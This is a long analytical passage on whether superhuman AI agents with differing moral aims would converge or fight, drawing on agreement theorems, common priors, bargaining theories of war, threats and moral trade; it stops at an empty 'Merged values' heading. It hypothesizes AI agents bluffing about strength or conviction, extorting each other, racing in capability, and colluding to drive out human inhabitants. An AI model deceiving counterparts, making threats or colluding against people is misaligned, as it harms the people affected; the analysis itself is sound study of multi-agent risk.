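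The agents now agree on a probability of 1/2, although the answer to their question is yes. Pooling all their information would not have improved their estimate, because it would also have left them with {1, 2}. In other cases, agents can agree on a less accurate estimate than pooling would give them. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, two agents each see a different coin, and both want to know whether the coins match. Both announce 1/2 forever, although they could settle the question by telling each other what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. If the coins were slightly biased toward heads, an agent's estimate would depend on which side it had seen, so the first announcement would reveal that side.

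Agreement can also come suddenly. For any number *n*, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for *n* − 1 steps and then agree. *Rational Dialogues* (2023), by the same two economists, proves that any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation, as long as an announcement of complete certainty is met with immediate agreement. In one of its examples, an expert keeps answering 3/4 and a partner keeps answering 1/4, until the partner switches to 3/4. A transcript of H and W repeating themselves would therefore not show that either was irrational, or that they would never agree.

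### How much communication agreement needs

A guarantee of eventual agreement would be worth little if the conversation outlasted the agents. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that this was why honest, rational people disagree, and proved that it was not. Suppose two agents with a common prior want their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 to differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If they take turns announcing their current estimates, they need at most

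1 / (δε²)

messages, no matter how much either of them knows. To come within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 messages. To come within 0.1 with probability 0.9, they need at most 1,000.

The proof tracks the average square of the agents' estimates, taken over all the states they might be in. When one agent hears the other's estimate, the average square of its new estimate exceeds that of the speaker's estimate by the average squared difference between the two. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1 because no estimate does, so the increases must stop after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

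Each message can be as short as "high", "medium" or "low", describing how the sender's estimate compares with that of a listener who had heard only the conversation. This increases the number of messages needed by at most a constant factor. Aaronson also extended the result to larger groups. If all the agents can message each other directly, the bound grows in proportion to the number of agents.

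Computation is a greater obstacle. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate perfect Bayesians, and its running time doesn't depend on how much they know. But the running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a term that equals a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. Aaronson conceded that the procedure is not practical, and superhuman intelligence would not make it practical, though someone may find a better one.

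Conversations between such agents would be unlike human arguments. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks it is 90%. She should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, because she expects whatever he knows to leave her own estimate unchanged on average. By contrast, Cowen and Hanson (2004) point out in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that people can usually predict on which side of their own opinion the other person's next one will fall.

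The guarantee also concerns only how closely the agents agree. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes, Aaronson's result does not show when the agreed estimate is approximately correct. Two AI systems that learned the same mistaken prior from the same human texts could quickly agree on a wrong answer.

### Where different priors come from

All these results rely on the *common prior assumption* that agents with the same information would have the same beliefs. Without it, agents can share everything they know and still disagree. Suppose H starts out 90% confident in some claim and W 10% confident. They hear an argument that both consider three times as likely to seem sound if the claim is true as if it is false. H's odds go from 9:1 to 27:1, and W's go from 1:9 to 1:3, so H is now about 96% confident and W 25%. Ten independent arguments of this strength would bring both of them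 above 99.9%. But an agent's prior also determines how strongly it takes an argument to support a claim. If W thought the argument three times as likely to seem sound if the claim was false, W's confidence would fall to about 4%, and more arguments of the same kind would move H and W further apart.

The economist John Harsanyi defended common priors by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He thought this evidence inconclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic bias. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let each person have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory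 derives both separately for each decision maker.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, offers an argument for common priors that begins with a single agent's beliefs about where its prior came from. He gives each agent a *pre-prior*, which represents what it would have believed before it knew which priors it and others would receive. An agent is *pre-rational* if its prior equals what it would get by updating this pre-prior on the news of who received which prior. In symbols, if *q* is H's pre-prior and *E* is any event,

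*q*(*E* | H has prior *P* and W has prior *P′*) = *P*(*E*).

If H and W had received each other's priors, the same condition would give

*q*(*E* | H has prior *P′* and W has prior *P*) = *P′*(*E*).

Suppose H believes that *E* would be just as likely if the priors had been swapped. The left-hand sides are then equal, so the two priors assign *E* the same probability, *P*(*E*) = *P′*(*E*). To keep a prior that differs from W's, H must believe that its own prior would have been different if the truth had been different, and that W's prior carries no further information. W must believe the same with the roles reversed.

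Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who disagree about whether the universe is finite. They can't attribute this to having inherited different genes for optimism, because which genes a child inherits has nothing to do with the size of the universe. Whether H and W can justify their different priors depends on how their developers chose their training. If H learned that the two companies had assigned their training data by a coin toss, it could not keep its prior and remain pre-rational.

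Real training is less symmetrical than a coin toss or genetic inheritance. One company may have taken more care than the other, and H could point to that. But W can examine the same records, so they would then be arguing about evidence. A deeper difficulty is that H must use some pre-prior to judge its own origins, and Hanson doesn't assume that different agents have the same one. The ordinary rules of probability also don't require an agent to be pre-rational. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a commentary on Hanson's argument, calls it "not clearly right" but says it would strongly support common priors if it were right.

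### Do the theorems apply to moral disagreement?

Aumann's theorem is about beliefs, so it applies to the moral dispute between H and W only if there is a fact about whether happy minds matter more than wild nature, as moral realists believe, and if H and W have a common prior over the possible answers. If moral convictions are desires, there is nothing to assign a probability to. If what is better for each agent depends on what its own idealized self would prefer, then H's 90% and W's 10% are answers to different questions, and both can be right.

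Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees agreement only on probabilities, so H and W could agree on every probability and still want different outcomes.

A realist can still make a good case that the theorem matters. Cowen and Hanson think it can apply even to morality, when people believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. One difficulty is that a basic moral truth, like a mathematical one, would presumably hold in every possible world, so there would be no possible state in which it is false. But a mathematician can be 80% confident in an unproved conjecture, and Bayesian theorists have represented such uncertainty with "impossible possible states", in which logical truths can be false. A realist could treat uncertainty about basic moral truths the same way.

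The realist can then argue that disagreement with an equally able reasoner is evidence. Cowen and Hanson imagine John and Mary glimpsing the same car from different windows. If Mary wants to know what the car was, she has no good reason to give her own impression more weight just because it is hers. Similarly, if W has considered every argument that H has and is still only 10% confident, W may have noticed something that H missed. To remain at 90%, H would have to believe that its training was a better guide to moral truth than W's. If H has no evidence for this that W could recognize, it seems to be favoring its own view just because it is its own.

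This reply gives H and W a reason to become less confident, but that doesn't mean they have found the truth. Lower confidence could still make peace easier. If both moved to 50% and had a *de dicto* desire to do what is best, they would have the same aims without settling the moral question. The agents must also report their estimates honestly, but agents with rival aims may gain by misreporting them.

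### Same values, limited computation

Agents can also disagree about what to do while sharing exactly the same values. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, model agents that have the same measure of welfare but too little computing power to work out every consequence of their actions. Each agent divides its effort between *breadth*, the number of individuals or groups and the interactions among them that it distinguishes, and *depth*, the number of steps ahead that it looks. In their simplest cost model, an agent with breadth *b* and depth *D* must satisfy

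α*b* + β*bD*ᵖ ≤ *B*,

where *B* is its budget, α and β are positive costs, and *p* is at least 1. If *p* = 1 and looking ahead accounts for nearly all the cost, an agent that doubles its breadth can look only half as far ahead.

Their worked example is a small social network with two extremists, two moderates and one connector who links the two pairs. A moderator chooses whether to sanction no one, only the extremists, or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarization immediately but cause resentment, which spreads widely if the connector is sanctioned. The table gives the total welfare an agent calculates for each option; numbers closer to zero are better.

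| Steps ahead | No sanctions | Extremists only | Extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

An agent that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, but one that looks ten steps ahead does not. Sanctioning the connector loses about 0.32 of welfare by the standard both agents accept. An agent that groups the connector with the extremists loses the same amount however far ahead it looks, because it must treat all three alike and so cannot choose the best option.

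The model assumes the agents know how the network behaves and always find the best plan within their limits, so the only source of error is how they allocate their budgets. Greater ability closes the gap in this example. Ten steps are enough to find the best option, and so is a representation with three groups, provided the connector has its own group. But an agent that put all its extra capacity into depth would never correct an error caused by lumping people together.

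The capacity the agents need depends on how much they care about the distant future. In the example, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so everything after step 50 carries only about 0.5% of the total weight. If each step counted for 99.9% as much, an agent would have to look about 5,300 steps ahead to leave out as little. Comparing plans can also become exponentially harder as agents look further ahead, in which case even much more capacity might add only a few steps.

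The agents in the model don't talk to each other, and they might close the gap sooner if they did. Cowen and Hanson describe an earlier result of Hanson's about agents with limited computing power who want their estimates to be as close as possible to those of a perfect Bayesian. Under certain further conditions, such agents can't agree to disagree about any matter of fact. An agent that had looked two steps ahead should therefore take into account another agent's report of what happens by step ten.

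Kanwal and colleagues suggest that ethical theories are strategies for using limited computation. Utilitarians consider many individuals in moderate depth, while contractualists consider a few in great depth. The authors call these descriptions caricatures. In their formal version, however, the two theories also judge outcomes differently, since utilitarians add up everyone's welfare and contractualists look at whoever does worst. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 1 units of welfare, and another gives them 4 each. The utilitarian prefers the first policy because its total is 11 rather than 8, and the contractualist prefers the second because its worst-off person has 4 rather than 1. Both calculations are complete, so more computing power would not bring the two any closer to agreement.

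## Game theory: when agents with different moral aims fight

Two agents who will never agree about ethics still have a reason to avoid war if both expect it to destroy things they value. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that they would do better to agree beforehand on a division that reflects their chances of winning, and keep what the war would have destroyed. To explain a war between rational parties, one therefore has to say what stopped them from making or keeping such an agreement. Fearon wrote about states, but his model needs only two parties with incompatible aims, some power and the ability to calculate, so it also fits H and W.

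### The bargaining range

Suppose H would win a war for the region with probability *p* = 0.6, and the winner would take all 100 units. The fighting itself would leave each side worse off by 0.1 of what the whole region is worth to it. By fighting, H can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of the region's value, and W can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. H therefore prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50 units, and W prefers any that gives it more than 30. Every division that gives H between 50 and 70 units is better for both of them than fighting.

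In general, if the costs are *c*ₕ for H and *c*ᵥᵥ for W, H's share can lie anywhere between

*p* − *c*ₕ and *p* + *c*ᵥᵥ.

The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so the range is never empty if fighting costs anything. Relative power affects only where the range lies. If H's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 70 to 90 units, and W would have to accept a worse bargain but would have no more reason to fight.

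Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability that H would win, even if neither side knows it. Neither side can prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share of the same expected size. And the parties must be able to divide the stake as finely as they like.

### What moral aims do to the range

This model measures the costs of war relative to the stakes. Fearon points out that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, their relative costs are large even if a war would do little damage. Moral aims can raise the stakes, which makes the relative costs smaller. The arithmetic illustration that follows extends the model and is not from Fearon's paper.

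Suppose H does not merely fail to benefit from land in W's hands but counts each unit of it as a loss of *k*, and W feels the same way about H's land. If H holds a share *x* of the region, the outcome is worth

*x* − *k*(1 − *x*) = (1 + *k*)*x* − *k*

to H. Each unit that changes hands now matters 1 + *k* times as much as before, while the cost of fighting is still 0.1. The effect is the same as dividing both sides' costs by 1 + *k*.

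| Loss per unit in the other's hands (*k*) | Units for H that both sides prefer to fighting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 70 |
| 1 | 55 to 65 |
| 9 | 59 to 61 |
| 99 | 59.9 to 60.1 |

Abhorrence narrows the range but never closes it, and disagreement without abhorrence does not narrow it at all. The two utilitarians A and B saw each other's favorite use of resources as wasteful, not evil, so their *k* would be zero or slightly below.

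These figures assume that war uses up something other than the disputed land, such as energy or machinery. Suppose instead that the only damage is that a fifth of the region is ruined, leaving neither minds nor forests there. If H thinks ruined land is as bad as wild land, because no happy minds live on either, and W thinks it is as bad as developed land, then *k* makes no difference and the range runs from 48 to 68 units. But if each thinks ruined land is worthless, and so better than land in the other's hands, the range closes once *k* reaches 1. With *k* = 9, no division would be better for both than war, although both would prefer ruining the whole region to either war or an even split. Whether the agents can both do better than war can therefore depend on whether each objects to the other's aim only because it takes up space or because the result seems worse than nothing.

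The range can also close if an agent values the fight itself. Fearon sets aside parties that enjoy fighting for its own sake, but a moral agent might believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment. Let *k* be zero again, and suppose H values punishing W at 0.25, which is more than the 0.1 it loses by fighting. H will then settle only for more than 75 units, but W will concede at most 70. A duty not to be complicit can also close the range. If W counts consenting to the loss of any wilderness as a harm of 0.25, it will concede at most 45 units, but H can expect 50 from fighting. This second problem may be easier to solve, since W might tolerate a boundary that it would refuse to agree to. Human bargainers sometimes refuse to trade what they hold sacred, and superhuman reasoners could have similar commitments if their designers instilled them or if they reasoned their way to them.

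### Hidden strength and hidden conviction

H and W can also fight when there are many settlements that both prefer to fighting, for example because they may disagree about who would win. If H puts its chance at 0.8 and W puts H's chance at 0.5, H will demand more than 70 units and W will concede no more than 60. With *k* = 0, their estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points to prevent a settlement. With *k* = 9, a gap of just over 2 points is enough, so agents that abhor each other's aims must estimate each other's strength far more accurately to avoid fighting.

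Aumann's theorem suggests that rational agents should not keep such different estimates, since each can treat the other's confidence as evidence. Fearon accepts that pooling their information would give them a common estimate. But each side gets a better deal if it seems stronger or readier to fight than it is. If H made smaller demands whenever W claimed to be ready to fight, W would always make that claim, and H would learn nothing from it. Fearon proved that, in a simple model where one side makes a single demand and does not choose it at random, talk that doesn't itself affect either side's payoffs does not change the risk of war.

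The war between Japan and Russia in 1904 shows how hard it can be to share military information. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more about both armies than Russia did, but the Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

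Even when both sides agree about *p*, one may rationally risk war because it is unsure how willing the other is to fight. Suppose H knows that war would cost W either 0.1 or 0.4, and thinks each equally likely. If H demands 70 units, W will accept in either case. If H demands all 100, W will accept only if its cost is 0.4. The larger demand gives H an even chance of getting the whole region, worth 1, and an even chance of a war worth 0.5 to it. That averages 0.75, which is more than the certain 0.7 from the smaller demand. H therefore rationally demands all 100, which leads to war half the time.

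Moral agents can also misrepresent how outraged they are. If *k* is zero for W, H can push it as far as 70 units. If W convinces H that its *k* is 9, H can push it only as far as 61. W could therefore gain up to nine units by pretending to be outraged, and H knows this, so H has reason to doubt W even when W is sincere. Fearon notes that a party can make its claims more believable by doing something costly that a less determined party would avoid, such as mobilizing troops, but the most convincing actions are often those that create a real risk of war.

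### Agreements that the parties cannot trust

Agents who know everything about each other may still fight if one of them would later have a reason to break an agreement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that several apparently different causes of war depend on large, rapid shifts in power.

Suppose H and W divide the region's output every year, both are very patient, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that output. H would win a war this year with probability 0.6, but from next year on it would win with probability 0.9. If W fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 0.8, or 32% of the output every year. If it waits, H will be able to expect 72% by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves W at most 28%. Even if H gave W the entire output this year, that would not make up for W's smaller share in every later year. Both would be better off than in a war now if H took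 60% forever. H would promise this today, but it would have no reason to keep the promise next year, so W attacks now.

In Powell's model, a patient agent in W's position attacks if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. Here Δ(1 − *d*) is 0.24 and *d* is 0.2. W does not have to fear that H will attack it. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

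Such shifts could be common among AI systems. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a war between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He expects AI capabilities to grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and systems may also improve themselves. Two lineages of AI systems that improved at different speeds would create the same problem for each other. Goldstein proposes capping increases in capability. A rising agent might even want to limit its own growth or give away some of its new power, because this could prevent an attack on it.

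An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose H would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if W did, and that war costs each side 0.1. H will keep the peace only if it has at least 65 units, and W only if H has at most 55. Both would prefer many divisions to open war, but under any division at least one of them gains by attacking first. With *k* = 0, this happens if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. With *k* = 9, the threshold is only 2 points.

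Conceding land can also shift power if the land is a source of strength. In 1939 Stalin seems to have thought he needed some tiny Finnish islands to defend Leningrad. Finland refused to give them to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns believed he would use them to press for more. H and W could face the same problem if the region supplies energy or computing power, because each unit W gave up would make H's next demand harder to refuse.

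More information does not solve these problems. Powell points to Britain in the late 1930s, which kept making concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. It went to war after becoming more confident that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him. Likewise, superhuman reasoners who came to understand each other perfectly might discover that they had good reason to fight.

Moral reasoning might help if it led an agent to conclude that it should keep promises even when breaking them would do more good. Such an agent could make agreements that a pure maximizer of happy minds could not. But W would need evidence that H was such an agent, and H would want to seem like one either way. The agents could also replace their separate goals with one compromise goal (a *value merger*) if each could verify that the other had changed.

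### Stakes that cannot be divided

Some moral aims cannot be partly achieved. Suppose W values wilderness only if at least 80 connected units stay wild, because it thinks an ecosystem is worthless once people have cut it up. W gains nothing from 40 units, and H will not accept the 20 or fewer it would have left if W were satisfied, so no division of the land is better for both than fighting.

Fearon grants that this could cause a rational war but doubts that it often does. Parties can usually add something else to the bargain, such as money. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. H could offer W a protected forest somewhere else. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done to allocate construction contracts. When a dispute over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian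 War, probably nobody suggested that the two candidates reign in alternate years. Fearon attributes this to the conventions of the time rather than to anything inherent in a throne that prevents sharing it.

Powell generalizes the point about lotteries. A war over an indivisible stake is already a lottery, but one in which both sides also suffer losses from fighting. H and W could instead hold a draw that gives H the whole region with probability 0.6 and W the whole region with probability 0.4. This would raise H's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 and W's from 0.3 to 0.4. But if W lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 0.3 by fighting. Unless something binds W to the result, H has no reason to take part. Powell concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because a bargain always exists but the parties lack a way to make each other keep it.

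An agent may also object to the lottery itself. If W thinks it is wrong to stake a forest on a random draw, it might refuse the lottery even though a war would be just as random and would burn some of the trees. A superhuman moral reasoner would presumably notice this inconsistency, but it might still conclude that gambling with something is morally different from failing to defend it.

### Would sufficiently rational agents ever fight?

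For every destructive war, there is some agreement that would have been better for both sides, and very intelligent agents should be able to find it. This suggests that superhuman reasoners might not fight at all. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the view that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another.

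Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, examined this view for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human or greater abilities. They call a conflict costly if there is another outcome that all the agents involved prefer. They distinguish two ways a terrible war could happen. The agents might be unable to avoid a costly conflict, or the conflict might be bad for humans but not costly for the agents.

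Two abilities would remove much of the danger. One is *credible disclosure*, which lets an agent prove facts about itself. Suppose W can prove its strength on a scale from 1 to 5. If its strength is 5, W will prove it to get a better deal. H then knows that silence means 4 or less, so W will also prove a strength of 4, and so on down the scale. W can no longer bluff, and if it stays silent, H can infer that its strength is 1. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, the agents might instead use a program that both have checked to inspect their forces and report only the probability that H would win.

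The other ability is *credible commitment*, which lets an agent bind its future behavior. With both abilities, H and W could establish that H's chance of winning is 0.6 and then either divide the land accordingly or draw lots for it. W would not need to attack a rising H if H could bind itself to take no more than 60% in later years. AI systems might be better at making such commitments than states, because another agent can in principle read a program's code but can't directly inspect a government's intentions.

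However, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which introduces the series that includes Clifton and colleagues' essay, describes two obstacles. The first is competition while several AI systems are quickly becoming powerful. An agent that stops to build tools for disclosure may fall behind, and one that opens itself to inspection may show a rival how to attack it. The second is that proving how a complex system will behave in every situation may be too hard even for a very capable agent, and W would have more to check as H became more intelligent. Agents could therefore become able to fight a devastating war before they could make the agreement that would prevent it.

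Disclosure and commitment also do not remove two causes of conflict. One is *miscoordination*. Suppose H binds itself to reject anything less than 65 units and W binds itself to reject anything less than 45. Each demand is compatible with some settlement in the range, but together they require 110 units. Even if the agents know everything about each other's strength, they fight because each committed before learning of the other's commitment. The ability to commit makes this possible, and both have a reason to hurry because whoever commits first usually gets the better share. Moral conviction could make miscoordination more likely. H might think it fair to divide land according to power, which would give it 60 units, while W might think equal shares are fair, and each might bind itself to what it believes is just.

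Agents can avoid such clashes if some solution stands out to both. Goldstein worries that humans and AI systems would lack these *focal points*, since an AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory that humans could spare in exchange for its restraint. Two AI systems may have more in common, but no single division of the region stands out to both when one thinks in terms of power and the other in terms of equality.

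The other remaining cause is a preference for conflict. If H is spiteful or wants to punish W, proving this to W only confirms that no settlement is possible. Greater intelligence would help H satisfy that desire but would not remove it. Clifton's group at the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore recommends studying where such preferences come from, since developers might be able to choose training environments that do not favor spite.

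The claim that sufficiently rational agents never fight is false, because the parties in Fearon's and Powell's models are perfectly rational by assumption and sometimes go to war anyway. It is more plausible that agents who can prove facts about themselves and bind their own behavior would fight far fewer wars than states do. But that depends on when they acquire those abilities and on what they want, and neither follows from being good at moral reasoning.

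*War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke's response to Fearon, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so war may not occur even when one of them is present. If states fight because of uncertainty, then whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance and cannot be fully explained. We can therefore use the bargaining model to identify changes that would make war between H and W more likely, but not to predict whether they will fight.

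*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that AI systems could fail catastrophically to reach a bargain with each other even if each does what its owners want, and that developers cannot safely leave the systems to solve this problem. Its reason for hope is that developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents that will succeed them. One danger is that developers settle on designs that cannot disclose information or commit to agreements, which would leave otherwise loyal systems with the resulting conflicts.

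### Threats against what an agent cares about

An agent can also use its power to extract concessions without starting a war. Forethought distinguishes threats from trades, which both parties can agree leave the world no worse. An agent that makes a threat commits to making the world worse by the other party's moral view unless that party gives something up.

In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he hands them over, he loses resources he could have used to do good. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

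Moral concern makes an agent especially vulnerable to threats. A rival can threaten a selfish agent only through things that affect that agent, and the agent can try to guard them. But Bob cares about animals everywhere, including those Alice controls, so she can threaten to harm them. She may also lose little by carrying out the threat, since she has no objection to harming them. H and W are vulnerable in the same way, because H cares about minds and W about forests far beyond any border they could defend.

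Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too, so an executed threat is a failed bargain, much like a war. Alice may have misjudged how firmly Bob would refuse. She may also carry out the threat to protect her reputation, which is one of Fearon's explanations for wars that seem not worth fighting. Alice has little to gain by threatening Bob if she knows he never gives in. But he has to convince her of this beforehand, and she has a reason to convince him that she will carry out the threat regardless.

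Carrying out threats does the most damage according to views that give great weight to bad outcomes. Suppose 99% of all resources produce good things, worth one unit per percent, and the remaining 1% goes to carrying out threats. If the resulting harm counts as one unit, the world is worth 99 − 1 = 98. If the same harm counts as 100 units, the world is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing even though almost all resources went to good things.

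Forethought describes several ways this could happen. A moral view may hold that suffering matters more than happiness. It may count goods and bads separately and limit the total value of goods without a comparable limit on bads, so that adding more good eventually cannot compensate. Or some terrible things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to outweigh them. If threats consumed a large fraction of resources, most of the hoped-for value could be lost even on views that weigh goods and bads equally.

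Threats can do damage even if nobody ever carries one out. Forethought suggests that agents with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to those with fewer scruples. Laws against threats might help, but agents with very different values might not all accept such a system, and it might not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied the problem in depth, and that little has been published about it, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. They still think preventing threats deserves considerable effort, even if it requires some sacrifice.

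### The causes among other multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the ways groups of AI systems can go wrong into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goals. In *conflict*, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In *collusion*, they cooperate when others would not want them to. War between H and W is conflict in this sense, and so is extortion. The clash between demands for 65 and 45 units is also conflict, because H and W want different things, although Clifton and colleagues would call it miscoordination.

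The report also lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilizing dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency and multi-agent security. The table pairs each cause of war with the closest risk factor.

| Cause of war | Can disclosure and commitment remove it? | Closest risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Yes, if agents can verify what others disclose | Information asymmetries |
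| Shifts in power and first-strike advantages | Yes, if agents can bind their later behavior | Commitment problems |
| Indivisible stakes | Yes, if agents can bind themselves to a lottery | Commitment problems |
| Incompatible demands | No, and early commitments can make it worse | Commitment problems |
| A preference for fighting or punishing | No | Selection pressures, if training or competition rewards aggression |

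Collusion is not in the table because it is a danger of peace. If people already live in the region, H and W could avoid a war by dividing it between themselves and driving the inhabitants out. In Fearon's model, this would be a successful bargain because the model includes only the parties that can fight.

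## Game theory: trade, compromise and merged values

The bargains considered so far divide the region as though every unit of land mattered equally to both agents. Each unit H gains is one W loses, so the two gain jointly only by avoiding the destruction of a war. But agents with different moral views often care most about different things. If each trades what it values less for what it values more, both can get much more of what they value than an even split would give them.

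### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, since he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither has changed the other's mind, but each has made a small sacrifice for what they consider a large moral gain.

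Ord defines *moral trade* as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. This section concerns its pure form, in which each party thinks the exchange makes the world better. If Victoria had simply paid a stranger to stop eating meat, only she would have gained morally.

Such trades are possible even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they send both to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can still make sense if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Rebecca would then see the two planned donations as equivalent to $500 for gun rights. She would prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as a dollar there did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

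Suppose only 10 of the region's 100 units contain living things, and W cares only about those 10. H values all 100 equally, as places for happy minds to live. If they drew lots for 50 units each, W would get 5 of the life-bearing units on average. They could instead give W all 10 and H the other 90.

| Arrangement | What H gets, of what it wants | What W gets, of what it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Even split by lot | 50% | 50% (on average) |
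| W takes the 10 life-bearing units | 90% | 100% |
| The same, if W values all untouched land equally | 90% | 10% |

The last row shows how much the gain depends on W's values. If W values every untouched unit equally, no other division does better, because the two percentages always add up to 100.

Trade creates a surplus but doesn't settle who gets it. Suppose each agent starts with five life-bearing units and 45 barren ones. W has no use for barren land, so it would gain even by trading all 45 barren units for one life-bearing unit. H would then have 94 units, and W would have six of the ten it cares about. H has reason to hold out for this deal, but W has reason to refuse it and press for more life-bearing units.

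Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Penalties and inspections help with the first problem, but contract law doesn't help with the second. W would likewise need to know that H would otherwise have developed the life-bearing land, since H could pretend to want it in order to be paid for leaving it alone. People might even start doing what others object to. In Ord's example, someone who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord expects the damage to be limited, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse overall.

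Agents that keep their promises even when this sets back their goals have an advantage in trade and compromise. As Ord points out, if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it would not harm anyone's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that an agent should break it when doing so has better results.

People occasionally make moral trades. Before the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. Someone in a swing state who preferred Ralph Nader could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader, who needed 5% of the vote to qualify for federal funding. Thousands of people posted offers. A later site, which would have canceled out donations to the two main parties and sent the money to charity, closed before it made any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions. Forethought expects superintelligent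 delegates to remove many of these obstacles, since they could search for exchanges that benefit both sides and perhaps write unbreakable contracts.

### Hybrid goods and small differences

In the version of the example where W cares about only ten units, the two views are resource-compatible, because the same region can satisfy both almost completely. Forethought gives a larger example, in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine. Agents may also value different places or kinds of resources, differ in how much they care about having things soon, or have different attitudes to risk. Majority rule could waste such opportunities for compromise, since a majority might ban something that it hardly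 cares about but a minority values highly.

Two views can also be compatible because one thing is good according to both, which Forethought calls a *hybrid good*. Someone who values only bliss and someone who mainly values wisdom might build a society whose members have both. A hybrid is better than dividing the resources if both sides value it highly enough. Of the two utilitarians, A values a unit of repeated bliss at 100 and a unit of long, varied lives at 10, while B values them at 0 and 100. If each takes half of the 100 units and builds its favorite, A's total is 5,500 and B's is 5,000. If they could instead design long, varied lives so blissful that each valued a unit at 90, using the whole region for such lives would give each a total of 9,000. If the best design they could find were worth only 40 per unit to each, each would get 4,000, and they would do better to split the region.

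Forethought doubts that good hybrid uses of resources exist for agents who think twice the resources are always worth twice as much. If each agent most values a highly specific use, anything that serves both is likely to be much less efficient by either agent's standard. How much each agent achieves will then depend mostly on the resources it controlled before any trade.

Agents whose views look most alike may have the least to gain from trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Claudia can trade with either of them, but Annie and Bob want the same temples and worshippers, and no single act of worship can honor both gods. A and B are in a similar position because they agree that only happiness matters, so they compete for everything that could produce it.

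Similarity is harmless when each agent also values what the other would do. When H and W differed by only 1% over the worth of a unit, they had little to gain from trade because neither would lose much if the other prevailed. Annie and Bob would each lose nearly everything if the other prevailed, but they also have little to gain from trade because neither has anything to offer that the other wants more.

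### Merged values

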